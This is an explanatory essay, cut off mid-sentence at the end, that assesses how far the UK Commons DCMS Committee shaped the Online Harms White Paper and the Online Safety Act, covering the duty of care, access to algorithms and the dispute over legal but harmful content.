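# The DCMS Committee's influence on the Online Harms White Paper and the Online Safety Act

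## The committee, the Act and the ways a committee can affect a law

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) Committee is a cross-party group of MPs in the House of Commons that scrutinises the UK government department responsible for culture and media. Between 2018 and 2022 it published a series of reports calling for laws to regulate social media companies. The government set out its own plans in the Online Harms White Paper in April 2019. A White Paper proposes future legislation, often with a public consultation. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. The committee dropped "Digital" from its name in April 2023 and had restored it by October 2026, but remained the same body.

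The Act does several things that the committee had asked for, but that doesn't prove the committee brought them about. Academics, children's charities and other parliamentary committees were pressing for regulation in the same years, and the government had begun its own work in 2017.

### What the Online Safety Act requires

The Act covers two main kinds of online service, provided they have links with the UK. According to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Woodhouse, 2026), these are "user-to-user" services, where people post and share their own material (social media platforms, forums, message boards, dating apps), and search services such as Google and Bing.

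The Act is based on the idea of a duty of care, which in this debate means a legal obligation on a service to take reasonable steps against harm to its users, judged by its systems and not by single posts. The Act splits this idea into specific duties. Providers must assess the risks on their services. They must then run "proportionate systems and processes" to protect users, as Murray (2026) told Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* when he was minister for online safety. A platform therefore breaks the law if it never assessed the risk, or if its arrangements for finding and removing illegal posts are inadequate, but not merely because one such post stays up for an afternoon.

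Every service within the Act's scope has duties about illegal content, and these are heaviest for a list of "priority offences" that includes terrorism, child sexual abuse and racially aggravated public order offences. Services that children are likely to use must also keep them away from material that is lawful for adults, such as content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Pornography sites must check ages. The Act places no general duty on platforms to deal with content that is "legal but harmful" to adults. The government removed that duty from the Bill in November 2022 and added tools that let users filter what they see.

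Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Act. It writes codes of practice, and a provider that adopts the measures in the relevant code counts as having met its duty. A provider that fails to meet its duty can face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its turnover, whichever is higher, and Ofcom can ask a court to order third parties to block the service.

Three years after the Act became law, only part of it was in operation. The illegal content duties took effect in March 2025 and the age checks at the end of July 2025. According to Ofcom's implementation roadmap (2023, last updated July 2026), a duty to report child sexual abuse material to the National Crime Agency began for user-to-user services on 7 April 2026 but had not yet begun for search services. By mid-2026, Ofcom had opened investigations into nearly 100 services.

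The Act's extra duties on the biggest platforms are taking the longest to come into effect. They apply to a class of large, high-reach "Category 1" services, and cover identity verification, enforcing their own terms of service, giving users control over what they see, and protecting journalism and content of democratic importance. None of these duties could start until Ofcom had decided which services belonged in the class. *OSA categorisation*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, recounts how a legal challenge by the foundation behind Wikipedia delayed that decision. Ofcom did not publish the register until 10 July 2026. It was still consulting on the extra duties that summer, and promised final statements by mid-2027 at the latest. The first transparency reports from these companies are also due in 2027.

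The codes keep changing. On 16 November 2026 Murray laid amendments to four of them, and one new code, before Parliament. Among other things, they recommend that certain services use "hash matching", which compares uploads against a database of known illegal material, to find child abuse images and terrorist content. Either House had 40 days to object.

There is also a dispute about whether Ofcom is using the powers it has. It came up on 3 November 2026 in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), which is so far available only as an uncorrected transcript. The chair opened by citing an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties began. Sir Jeremy Wright, who was Secretary of State when the White Paper came out, answered that harms might be multiplying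 as fast as the regulator dealt with them, but he also thought the Act allowed for more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. Damian Collins, a former chair of the DCMS Committee, disagreed with Ofcom's written statement to the Lords committee that platforms have no obligation to scan proactively for illegal content. He said Parliament had intended such an obligation and that the Act's duty to prevent access to illegal content provides for it.

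Whoever is right, the dispute complicates any account of influence, because a committee can persuade ministers and see its demand become law without much changing on the platforms.

### What a select committee can and cannot do

The DCMS Committee is a select committee. Select committees take evidence and make recommendations but cannot make law. Each government department has one in the Commons, with up to 11 members according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. Ministers and others on the government payroll cannot sit on them. Chairs usually try to get every member to agree to a report, because unanimous reports are more likely to win support across the parties.

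A committee's main formal power is to "send for persons, papers and records", which means summoning witnesses and demanding documents. According to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*, a committee cannot use this power to compel MPs, peers or ministers to attend, and it is generally thought to have no means of enforcing a summons against anyone else. Committees mostly rely on good will and on the embarrassment a refusal would cause.

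The DCMS Committee tested this power harder than most committees during its inquiry into disinformation and "fake news". Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum on EU membership, declined an invitation to give evidence and then ignored a formal order. The whole House of Commons then ordered him to attend, the first such order in nearly a century, and he ignored that too. Evans (2021) recounts in *Will they come when you do call for them?* that the House found him in contempt and voted on 2 April 2019 to admonish him, and that less than four months later he became the Prime Minister's chief political adviser. Evans, who spent 38 years as a Commons official, concluded that the threat had very little effect on someone who refused to be impressed by it.

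The committee published internal Facebook papers, but it never got Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to appear. The papers were held by a Mr Kramer, who ran Six4Three, an American app company that was suing Facebook. The publications list for the inquiry, UK Parliament's *Disinformation and 'fake news'*, includes a complaint of 21 November 2018 that Kramer had failed to comply with an order. Two weeks later the committee published a selection of the papers. The same list includes repeated letters to Zuckerberg from October 2017 to November 2018.

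The government almost always responds to a committee's report. By convention, ministers reply within two months and say which recommendations they accept, but this too depends on their cooperation. In June 2026 the chair of a different committee complained that a reply was two months overdue. The Deputy Speaker said she had "no power to compel the Department to produce a response" (Hansard, *Point of Order*, 2026).

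### The order of events

A Green Paper is an early consultation document, less settled than a White Paper. The government published the draft Bill so that Parliament could examine the proposed law before the formal Bill.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 September 2017 | DCMS Committee opens its disinformation inquiry |
| October 2017 | Government publishes its Internet Safety Strategy Green Paper |
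| 29 July 2018 | Committee's interim report on disinformation |
| 23 October 2018 | Government replies to the interim report |
| 18 February 2019 | Committee's final report on disinformation |
| 8 April 2019 | Online Harms White Paper |
| 9 May 2019 | Government replies to the final report |
| 12 May 2021 | Draft Online Safety Bill |
| 14 December 2021 | A Joint Committee of MPs and peers reports on the draft Bill |
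| January 2022 | DCMS Committee reports on the draft Bill |
| 17 March 2022 | Government introduces the Online Safety Bill |
| 24 March 2022 | Government replies to the DCMS Committee's January report |
| 26 October 2023 | Online Safety Act becomes law |

The White Paper came only seven weeks after the final disinformation report, which left very little time for a department to take in a new proposal, agree it with other departments and publish it. Where the two documents agree, the interim report of the previous July is therefore a likelier source than the final one. The government also published its decisions before it replied to the committee, a month before in 2019 and a week before in 2022. In those replies, "we accept this recommendation" could easily mean "we have already announced this".

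### Four routes from a committee to a law

A committee can affect a law most directly by recommending something that the government then does. In *Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of the Constitution Unit, a research centre at University College London, tried to measure how often this happens. They classified the recommendations that seven Commons committees made between 1997 and 2010, then checked which ones the government accepted in its replies and which it went on to implement. They also interviewed people involved. Governments accepted around 40% of the recommendations and implemented a similar share. Small requests did better, but about a third of the recommendations calling for significant policy change still succeeded.

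By this rough benchmark, the DCMS Committee did about as well as committees generally do if it got four in ten of its requests. Its central demand, legally binding regulation of an industry that had largely regulated itself, was a large request, so one in three is the fairer comparison there. But the benchmark doesn't show whether a committee caused the changes it recommended. A committee could score very well by recommending what the department already planned to do, and would score badly if it asked for something difficult ten years too early, even if it had started the argument. Russell and Benton were aware of this and described several kinds of influence that their count of recommendations could not capture, such as putting a neglected subject on the agenda or making officials wary of having to defend a weak policy in public.

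A committee can also affect a law when the government publishes a bill in draft. Select committees usually have little formal part in making legislation, because a separate committee examines each bill line by line. A draft gives them a text to work on while ministers can still change it without embarrassment. They can have some effect even without a draft. *The Role of Select Committees*, a book chapter that follows 12 bills through Westminster, finds that they influenced those bills extensively by setting the agenda, informing other members, shaping debate and encouraging amendments. The difficulty with the online safety legislation is that two committees worked on the same draft. The Joint Committee, which was set up only to examine that draft, reported first.

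Publicity is the third route, and the hardest to trace. Hearings with well-known witnesses and leaked company papers get into the news and can make a subject urgent for a minister who would have preferred to delay it. The DCMS Committee was very good at using publicity in this way. But newspapers and a whistleblower made the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, a huge story in the spring of 2018, and it would have been one without any committee.

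Finally, a committee can affect a law when its members move to other posts and take their opinions with them. Damian Collins is an obvious example. He chaired the DCMS Committee from 2016 to 2019, the whole period of its disinformation reports, and in 2021 he chaired the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill. The Joint Committee's transcript, *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), records that he chaired the session on 4 November at which the Secretary of State, Nadine Dorries, and her technology minister, Chris Philp, gave evidence. Collins took over Philp's job eight months later, and his official biography, *Damian Collins*, dates his time as a minister in the department from 8 July to 27 October 2022.

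It matters to some extent that the same person pressed for the law, led the scrutiny of its draft and then answered for it in the Commons. On 12 July 2022, newly appointed as a minister, Collins (2022), in *2022 Statement on the Online Safety Bill*, told MPs that he had worked on these issues "for a number of years". But he was a minister for less than sixteen weeks, during which two Prime Ministers left office, and after that July debate the Commons did not return to the Bill until December, when he had gone. His few months chairing the Joint Committee probably mattered more. They also make the evidence harder to interpret, since a demand that appears first in a DCMS Committee report and then in a Joint Committee report may have had the same champion both times.

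### How to tell whether the committee made a difference

For any particular demand, four tests help.

Matching wording is the strongest evidence of influence when the wording is distinctive. Many people in 2018 wanted "an independent regulator", so finding that phrase in both a committee report and a White Paper proves almost nothing. An unusual category or an exact figure that appears in both would be much better evidence.

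A committee's demand can explain a government decision only if the demand came first. Governments make decisions some time before they publish them, so the fact that a report appeared a few weeks before a White Paper does not show that the demand came before the decision.

If others had asked for a measure before the committee did, the committee cannot claim to have thought of it. It may still have helped by giving the idea the backing of a cross-party group of MPs who had heard the evidence.

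Whether the people who took the decision credit the committee is useful but partial evidence of its influence. In evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee, Wright recalled choosing between a list of rules for platforms and a duty of care. He said he was persuaded to choose the duty of care by Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and Will Perrin, who developed the proposal with her. He did not mention the DCMS Committee in that account. However, he was speaking more than seven years after the event, with Woods giving evidence alongside him and Collins also present. He was also explaining why he chose one model of regulation over another, not why the government decided to legislate at all. Public pressure from the committee could have influenced that decision more than the two academics did.

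Some of these tests are more decisive than others. If the committee made a demand after the government had already decided, the committee did not cause the decision, however similar the wording. If others had made the same demand first, the committee can be credited at most with adding pressure, not with originating the idea. A lack of credit from ministers is weaker evidence against influence than either of these, because a minister who acts early to avoid difficult questions from a committee has no reason to record that motive.

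## From the disinformation reports to the Online Harms White Paper

Most of the DCMS Committee's disinformation inquiry dealt with Facebook's handling of personal data, the Cambridge Analytica affair, Russian propaganda and the rules on political advertising. The committee's proposals for regulating social media fill only part of one chapter of the final report. The case that the committee shaped the Online Safety Act rests largely on that chapter and the earlier version of the proposals in the interim report.

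### What the committee asked for

In July 2018, the committee recommended a new legal category for social media companies, which had long been the subject of argument over whether they were publishers or platforms. Publishers, such as newspapers, are legally responsible for what they print. Social media companies preferred to call themselves platforms, which merely carry what other people write. The committee thought neither term fitted. Under its proposal, the companies would become liable for harmful content posted by their users once someone had identified it as harmful.

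The government's October 2018 reply did not mention the proposed new category, so the committee repeated the proposal in its final report in February 2019. It cited Sharon White, then chief executive of Ofcom, who had called the category "very neat".

The committee also wanted a compulsory code of ethics, written by technical experts and overseen by an independent regulator, that would set out what is and is not acceptable on social media. The committee modelled it on Ofcom's Broadcasting Code, which sets standards for television and radio. Companies would have to act on harmful and illegal content that users reported, and on content they should easily have found themselves. If they failed to do so, the regulator could take them to court and they would face large fines. The committee extended these obligations to the "technical engineers involved in creating the software".

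The regulator would have a legal right to any relevant information, access to companies' algorithms and security mechanisms, and the ability to take up complaints from the public. A levy on technology companies would fund the regulator. The committee first suggested a levy in 2018, to strengthen the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. The committee compared this with the way banks fund the Financial Conduct Authority.

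Germany was the committee's main example of a country where legislation had worked. A German law in force since January 2018 required companies to remove hate speech within 24 hours, and one in six of Facebook's moderators now worked in Germany. The committee called this "practical evidence that legislation can work". It is evidence that a law can make a company hire moderators, but the committee gave no figures on whether German users saw less hate speech.

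### Whether the committee called for a duty of care

The White Paper's central proposal was a statutory duty of care, which the committee had not asked for in its final report. The phrase "duty of care" appears only once in the report's 317 paragraphs, in paragraph 32, which cites Sharon White's evidence to the committee in October 2018. She said that one approach for a regulator of online content could be to ask whether companies had "the systems and the processes and the governance in place" to satisfy the country that there was a duty of care, or that they were dealing with harms effectively. None of the committee's 51 conclusions and recommendations uses the phrase.

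The belief that the committee called for a duty of care probably comes from the publicity around the report. Sharecast's *MPs call for urgent tightening of regulations on social media companies* attributes to the report the conclusion that the big companies were "failing in the duty of care they owe to their users". The Hexham Courant, a local newspaper, attributes the remark to Collins, and the text of the report supports that attribution.

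In that sentence, Collins was accusing the companies of failing in a duty they already owed, so even as a statement of the committee's view, it was not a call for a new law. When he described the law he wanted, in the DCMS Committee's *Democracy is at risk from the relentless targeting of citizens with disinformation*, an online summary of the report, he asked for "a code of conduct written into law by Parliament" and an independent regulator. The committee's announcement, as reprinted in Inforrm's *DCMS Committee publishes its final report* (2019), also lists the code and the regulator among the report's demands, but not a duty of care.

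A broadcaster chooses every programme it transmits, so Ofcom can fairly hold it responsible for a single one. Large social media companies don't choose the millions of posts that users publish each day. A regulator that applied broadcasting standards to them would have to either rule on enormous numbers of individual posts or push companies into checking everything before it appeared. A duty of care avoids this because it applies to a company's systems.

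The committee's plan included some of this second approach, since it wanted companies to have "relevant systems in place" for finding and removing harmful material. But its code would start by defining harmful content, and companies would be liable for failing to act against it. White's answer, which the committee printed without changing its plan, was closer to the eventual Act than anything the committee recommended.

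### The White Paper and the government's replies

The culture department and the Home Office jointly published the Online Harms White Paper on 8 April 2019. It proposed a duty of care for companies that let people share or find user-generated content, or interact with each other online. The duty would cover search engines, forums and messaging services as well as social media. The table compares the White Paper's proposals with the committee's demands.

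| What the committee wanted | What the White Paper proposed | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A new category of company, neither platform nor publisher | No new category; the law would apply according to what a service lets its users do | No |
| Legal liability for harmful content once identified | A duty of care covering a company's systems, with existing liability for individual posts left alone | Partly |
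| A compulsory code of ethics defining harmful content | Codes of practice from the regulator on how to meet the duty | Partly |
| An independent regulator | An independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one | Yes |
| Powers to demand information and inspect algorithms | Powers to demand information, including about the effect of algorithms on what users see | Mostly |
| Court action by the regulator and large fines | Substantial fines, with consultation on blocking services and on making senior managers liable | Mostly |
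| A levy on the industry | Funding from the industry, through fees, charges or a levy | Yes |
| A regulator that takes up complaints from the public | No rulings on individual disputes; consultation on "super-complaints" by approved organisations | Mostly no |

Judged by the number of its demands that were met, the committee did rather well. But those were demands that almost anyone who wanted to regulate an industry would make: a regulator, fines, a right to information and a way of paying for the system. The committee's more distinctive demands did much worse. The White Paper included no new category of company and no code modelled on broadcasting, and the government consulted on holding senior managers to account rather than the software engineers the committee had wanted to cover.

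The government rejected the new category in its reply of 9 May 2019, which UK Parliament lists as a special report of the committee. The White Paper had already explained why. Under the rules then in force, a company that hosted illegal content became liable only if it knew about the content and failed to remove it promptly. Ministers had considered changing those rules but decided that this alone would not change companies' behaviour enough. They preferred to keep the existing liability for individual posts and add a regulator that could examine a company's whole operation. The committee's proposal would have extended the existing approach, in which a company acts once someone points out a problem, from illegal content to harmful content.

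The government's earlier reply, in October 2018, had offered the committee less. The government accepted that "fake news" was a misleading term and agreed to use "disinformation" instead. It rejected a proposal to make digital literacy a "fourth pillar" of education, beside reading, writing and maths, because schools already taught it. It was still gathering evidence on a levy to pay for that teaching. The next day Jeremy Wright, then Secretary of State, told the committee that a levy was "something that is worth considering" if regulators were to take on more work, but that he did not think the Information Commissioner was short of money for its existing work. In its final report, the committee complained that the government had not properly answered several of its recommendations.

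### Where the duty of care came from

Lorna Woods and William Perrin had developed the duty of care model for the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation, in the first half of 2018, before the committee's interim report. They took it from older areas of law, particularly health and safety at work. British law places a general duty on employers to keep their workers reasonably safe, instead of trying to list every dangerous machine. Employers assess the risks in their own workplaces, and an inspector can step in if they do it badly. Woods and Perrin argued that a social media company could be regulated in the same way, because it designs and controls the space in which its users meet. A general duty would also keep up with new products better than a list of banned content, which Parliament or a regulator would constantly have to revise.

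Two other parliamentary committees recommended a duty of care before the White Paper came out. The Commons Science and Technology Committee did so at the end of January 2019, after an inquiry into social media and young people's health, and the Lords Communications Committee followed in March. The DCMS Committee's final report, published between the two, was the only one of the three that did not recommend a duty of care.

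Wright's later account, that Woods and Perrin persuaded him, agrees with this, as does evidence from the time. When the DCMS Committee asked him about regulation in October 2018, he said he would start with the harms, then ask what responsibilities "we can legitimately expect online entities to have", and then ask what systems should support those responsibilities. He may not have settled on a duty of care by then, but his answer suggests he was thinking along those lines four months before the committee published its plan for a code.

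The committee has a weak claim to the White Paper's main idea, the duty of care. It did not recommend the duty, others had proposed it earlier, and the minister who adopted it credits them.

### What the committee could still have influenced

The committee has a better claim to have influenced the decision to legislate at all, but the timing weakens this claim too. The committee noted in its interim report that the government had already announced a White Paper on making the internet and social media safer, so the report cannot have caused that announcement.

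The government committed itself further to legislation before the committee published its final report on 18 February 2019. In a speech on 5 February, Margot James, the digital minister, said that platforms had agreed to at least fifteen voluntary codes of practice since 2008. She called the results "an absolute indictment" of a system that relied too little on law, and said the White Paper would set out new legislation.

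The inquiry's public hearings, as distinct from its reports, may well have made legislation look more urgent. The committee had been questioning technology companies in public since early 2018, and its most dramatic hearings, on Cambridge Analytica, took place that spring, just before or around the time that ministers promised the White Paper. No minister has credited the hearings with this effect in the evidence described here, and press coverage of Cambridge Analytica would have pushed ministers in the same direction.

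Facebook had stopped opposing regulation in principle. Richard Allan, one of its vice presidents, told the committee in November 2018 that the company wanted "the right kind of regulation", partly to get out of a "confrontational mode" with politicians. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, advised the committee not to take this at face value, saying that Facebook had publicly supported a Californian privacy law while privately lobbying against it. Still, a minister who proposed regulation in 2019 did not face an industry that openly rejected the idea.

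The committee could also have influenced the contents of the White Paper. In October 2018 Wright described his exchanges with it as "an iterative process". He said its final report would be "quite helpful, frankly", in informing the department's conclusions before it wrote the White Paper. Even allowing for ministers' usual politeness to the committees that question them, this remark shows that the department had not finished its work and expected to read the report.

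In July 2019, after the White Paper had come out, the government thanked the DCMS Committee for its work. This is weaker evidence of the committee's influence than Wright's October remark, because ministers routinely thank committees and Wright spoke while the policy was still undecided. Together, the two statements make it likely that officials knew of the committee's demands when they wrote the White Paper. This could have helped to secure heavy fines and strong information powers, but other people wanted those too, and nothing in the White Paper's wording on either points to the committee in particular.

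### The veto and the choice of Ofcom

The committee published a short report on the White Paper in early July 2019. It complained mainly that the government had said too little about elections and political advertising. It also asked for a veto over the appointment of the new regulator, so that ministers could not choose on their own who would have so much influence over what people may say online. The Treasury Committee already had such a veto over the leadership of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts.

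The DCMS Committee did not get the veto it wanted over appointments at the online harms regulator. In February 2020 the government said it was minded to make Ofcom the regulator, and it confirmed this in December. Under Ofcom's existing appointments system, ministers choose the chair. The committee can question their preferred candidate in public and give its opinion, but it cannot block the appointment.

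The committee's recommendations had little influence on the choice of Ofcom as regulator, since they never named a body. The final report says only that Ofcom would need new investigatory powers if it were asked to take on the role. In 2018 the committee had focused more on the Information Commissioner's Office, which it wanted to be an effective "sheriff in the Wild West of the Internet".

Others were more definite. Woods and Perrin had proposed Ofcom, and the Science and Technology Committee and the Lords committee both favoured it. Ofcom had also been making its own case before the DCMS Committee gave Sharon White a prominent hearing in October 2018, though the hearing may have helped it. On 13 July, two weeks before the interim report, she had publicly called for greater regulation of social media and promised to publish an outline of how it could work.

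### Access to algorithms

The committee demanded access to algorithms, and the government had moved towards its position by the time of the Act. These algorithms are the instructions a service uses to decide which posts, videos or search results to show each user. The committee worried that companies depend on advertising and so have a reason to promote whatever holds people's attention. It said that algorithms will "always" prioritise negative stories because people share them more often. That claim was too strong, but the underlying problem was real, because nobody outside a company could check what its algorithms were promoting.

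In February 2019 the committee therefore recommended that the regulator have access to companies' algorithms, to make sure they were operating responsibly. White had already told it that legal powers to gather information would be "absolutely fundamental" for any regulator of social media.

The White Paper partly followed the Committee's recommendations, proposing that the regulator could require companies to provide information about how their algorithms affect what users see. The weakness of such a power is that the regulator relies on the company's own description. For example, a video service might truthfully report that it ranks videos by their relevance to each user. A regulator that could observe the system through a test account, set up as a 13-year-old girl who had searched for diets, might find that the service treated an hour of videos about starving oneself as relevant to her.

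The committee returned to the subject in January 2022, in its report on the draft Online Safety Bill. In paragraph 33 it recommended that Ofcom be able to audit companies' systems confidentially, to see how they worked in practice. Confidentiality answered the objection that companies treat these systems as trade secrets and that spammers could exploit the details.

The Act gives Ofcom roughly what the committee wanted, and in some respects more:

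- It can demand information from a company, and a company that fails to comply may commit a criminal offence.
- It can require a company to let it watch remotely, in real time, as an algorithm operates or goes through a test.
- It can require a report from an outside expert.
- It can carry out an audit, including on the company's premises.

On this demand, the committee passes some of the tests that it fails on the duty of care. It asked for access before the White Paper was published and wanted more than the White Paper offered, and the law ended up closer to the committee's position than to the government's original one. The committee also kept asking, which committees often fail to do once the press has stopped covering a report.

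There is no evidence that the DCMS Committee, rather than others, changed ministers' minds. The Joint Committee had already reported on the same draft Bill. Ministers added the power to watch algorithms remotely only in 2023, more than four years after the DCMS Committee's first request for access. By then the Bill was in the House of Lords, where peers were pressing ministers on many of its details.

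## The 2022 report and the dispute over legal but harmful content

The draft Online Safety Bill of May 2021 covered illegal content, content harmful to children and, on the largest services only, content harmful to adults. The part about adults caused the most argument because it covered legal speech. The DCMS Committee proposed fixes to it in January 2022, and ministers dropped it ten months later.

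### How the draft Bill dealt with content harmful to adults

The DCMS Committee's *The Draft Online Safety Bill and the legal but harmful debate* (2022) explains that, under these provisions, content could count as harmful to adults in two ways. The Secretary of State could name a type of content as "priority" content in regulations. Otherwise, content counted if a company had reasonable grounds to believe that it carried a material risk of a "significant adverse physical or psychological impact" on an adult "of ordinary sensibilities". The risk could come from the content itself or from the way it spread, so a company had to consider how many people might see it and how fast.

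Each Category 1 service then had to assess the risk of such content on its platform. Under clause 11, it also had to set clear and accessible terms of service covering that content and apply them consistently. The draft Bill required services to protect children from harmful content, but it did not require any company to remove lawful content that harmed adults.

Critics expected companies to delete recovery diaries along with posts that encourage eating disorders. For example, a woman might write on a large platform that she has lived on 500 calories a day for a month. The post is legal, and she may be describing the worst point of an illness from which she has recovered or urging other people to join her. If the platform's terms ban content that encourages eating disorders, the company has to enforce that ban across millions of posts, mostly with software that can't reliably distinguish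 between the two. It risks a penalty if it misses too many harmful posts, but loses almost nothing if it deletes a recovery diary.

But the company could also write terms that allow every post about dieting, and could even recommend such posts to users. If it applied those terms consistently, it would have met its duty and Ofcom could not object. Many supporters of regulation therefore thought the duty was weak. Both criticisms were correct, because the duty was strictest for the companies that promised their users the most.

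### What the committee heard

techUK, the trade association for technology companies, told the committee that the duties could require companies to "prevent access to a wide range of lawful content". The civil liberties groups Big Brother Watch and Open Rights Group warned of censorship, as did Coadec, which represents start-ups. These groups also expected legal challenges and thought that heavy regulation would favour big companies over small ones. That last point was weak as an objection to the adult duties, which applied only to the big companies.

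Reset, a campaign group that works on technology and democracy, praised the government for including lawful content, and gave bullying, Covid disinformation and pro-suicide material as examples of what would otherwise be left out. It accepted that this posed a danger to free expression, and proposed to address it by focusing on how content spreads, since companies could stop recommending harmful posts, or stop people making money from them, without deleting anything.

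Glitch, a charity that campaigns against online abuse, said that most online abuse of women was legal but harmful, so removing the category would weaken the Bill where women most needed it. Its founder, Seyi Akiwowo, and Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, also rejected the idea that protecting women meant sacrificing free speech, since abuse silences people too. Over 69% of participants in Glitch's workshops said they would keep censoring themselves online because they feared how others would respond. People who attend workshops on online abuse are hardly typical users, but the figure shows that fear of other users can deter people from lawful speech even when a platform removes nothing.

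### Two committees, two remedies

The DCMS Committee kept the category of lawful but harmful content and tried to define it better. It made four main proposals:

- Companies "must balance" free expression against safety, and Ofcom would check that they had done so. The draft Bill asked them only to "have regard to" free expression, which one witness called "very ineffectual".
- The definition of harm would take account of context, the speaker's position and intentions, how susceptible the audience was, and whether the content was accurate.
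- The Bill would list measures short of removal, such as labelling a post, covering it, recommending it less or disabling the share button.
- Both Houses of Parliament would have to vote for any regulations that named a new type of harmful content.

These changes would have helped the woman with the recovery diary. A moderator would have had to consider what she meant and who was likely to read her post, and could have left it up with a warning. The changes would also have made the system much harder to run, because software is poor at judging intentions and a company may know very little about a speaker's position.

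The committee also worked against its own aim of a tighter definition by proposing that harmful content include anything that risked undermining the rights or reputation of others, national security, public order, or "public health or morals". It took this list from international human rights law, which allows a state to restrict speech on these grounds if it can show that the restriction is necessary. The committee would have made the same grounds part of the definition of what companies had to address. The definition would have been broad because much satire and investigative journalism damages somebody's reputation, and almost anything can offend somebody's idea of morals.

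The Joint Committee, which had reported in December 2021, wanted to replace clause 11 with a duty on companies to run proportionate systems to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks from a fixed list of harms. The list included abuse based on characteristics such as race or sex, threats, unsolicited pictures of genitals, dangerous health disinformation and the promotion of self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom would write a code that companies had to follow.

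The DCMS Committee objected that the list mixed crimes, things that might soon become crimes and things that were simply lawful, and that it could miss much of the abuse that women face. It also reported that people on both sides thought the Joint Committee had merely "rebranded" clause 11. That was unfair, because clause 11 let a platform decide to welcome posts that promoted starvation, while the Joint Committee's plan would have required it to reduce the risk from them, whatever its terms were.

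The UK Government rejected the Joint Committee's plan, arguing in its reply that companies would have to limit lawful material online that a newspaper remained free to print, and that Ofcom would gain too much power over what people may say. Labour's shadow culture secretary, Lucy Powell, disagreed. She said at the Bill's second reading in April 2022 that the Joint Committee's approach would have made the Bill stronger and reduced concerns about free speech, according to the official record reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2022).

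### The eight accepted recommendations

The government published its reply to the DCMS Committee at 1 pm on 24 March 2022, according to the parliamentary record of the Committee's special report, *The Draft Online Safety Bill and the legal but harmful debate* (HC 1221, 2022). The Bill had come out a week earlier.

The same day, the committee announced that the government had accepted eight of its key recommendations, which the new Bill already reflected. In the announcement, *Committee calls for clarity on plans for new joint committee* (2022), its chair, Julian Knight, called the committee's scrutiny "instrumental in bringing about changes". The announcement names only two of the eight recommendations: a stronger role for Parliament in deciding what counts as legal but harmful, and more detail about how companies should prevent users from encountering illegal content.

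Before the DCMS Committee called for a stronger role for Parliament, the Joint Committee had recommended that both Houses approve any addition to its list of harms. When ministers announced on 17 March that the regulations would need the approval of both Houses, they presented the change as a partial response to the Joint Committee.

There is a stronger case that the DCMS Committee influenced the extra detail about measures. The Joint Committee had asked for binding codes of practice, while the DCMS Committee had asked for illustrative lists of measures in the Bill itself, which is closer to what the government did. According to the UK Government's *Government response to the Joint Committee report* (2022), ministers refused to make the codes binding but added categories of measures to the Bill, including regulatory compliance, the design of a service's features and policies on terms of use.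 They did not credit the DCMS Committee with the idea, but they were responding to a different committee.

The Bill also included a schedule of the most relevant criminal offences, as the committee had requested. But the Joint Committee had asked for one too, and the government said it was accepting the Joint Committee's recommendation. Ministers said they had adopted 66 of the Joint Committee's recommendations in all.

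The Joint Committee unsurprisingly got most of the credit. It heard more than 50 witnesses and received over 230 written submissions in little more than three months, according to Walsh (2021) in *Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee*. The two inquiries overlapped so much that the government sent both committees the same evidence, as DCMS and the Home Office's *Written evidence submitted by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* shows.

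The timing adds little to the case that the committee influenced the Bill. Ministers had about seven weeks between its report and the Bill, and they announced several changes well before the end of that period. *Regulating online harms* (Woodhouse, 2022), a briefing for MPs dated 10 March, already had a chapter on changes announced in February and March.

### The committee's objection to a permanent joint committee

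The DCMS Committee's most distinctive recommendation concerned its own position. It opposed the Joint Committee's proposal for a permanent committee of MPs and peers to oversee digital regulation. It had written to the Secretary of State against the idea in November 2021, before the Joint Committee reported. In January 2022, it argued that existing committees already did this work and that a second body could put competing political pressures on Ofcom. Knight told the Commons that the plan would set a precedent for bypassing select committees.

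The government agreed, saying in paragraph 104 of its reply that it saw "real risks of duplication" and did not support the Joint Committee's recommendation. That same morning, however, Nadine Dorries, the Secretary of State, told MPs that a joint committee to examine the working of the Act was still "under consideration". Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2022) records her distinction between a committee created by statute, which ministers had ruled out, and one that Parliament could set up under its own standing orders. Knight asked the Speaker whether written commitments to a committee ought to last "more than 24 hours".

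The DCMS Committee probably influenced the government on this point, because it had openly opposed the Joint Committee and the government had sided with it in writing. But the DCMS Committee was defending its own remit, and its success did not change what platforms had to do.

The committee was less successful in limiting ministers' power over Ofcom. In July 2022 it proposed amendments to stop the Secretary of State directing or blocking Ofcom's codes before Parliament saw them. SCL's *DCMS Select Committee issues report on Online Safety Bill* (2022) reports the committee's view that everything else in the Bill depended on an independent regulator. The Act still lets ministers direct Ofcom to change a draft code, but only on specified grounds such as national security and public safety.

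### Why ministers removed the adult duties

The Bill of March 2022 kept clause 11's approach but narrowed it. Category 1 services would have to address only the types of harm that Parliament had approved, and say whether they banned, limited or promoted content of each type. They would also have to give adults tools to control what they saw.

Ministers were still refining this system that summer. Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2022) reproduces a 7 July statement in which they said they planned to have Ofcom report on how common priority harmful content was on smaller services. Boris Johnson announced his resignation as Prime Minister the same day. Several Conservative MPs disliked the adult duties, and the Bill stalled while the party changed leader twice.

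In late November 2022 a new Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, removed the duties. She argued that they gave companies a reason to remove lawful speech and created a class of speech between legal and illegal. Ministers had used much the same argument against the Joint Committee in March, when defending clause 11. In *2022 Statement on Government Amendments to the Online Safety Bill*, Scully (2022), a minister in the department, announced a plan to send the Bill back to a Commons committee to examine the changes. He expected the Bill to reach the Lords in January.

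The Act replaced the adult duties with these rules for Category 1 services:

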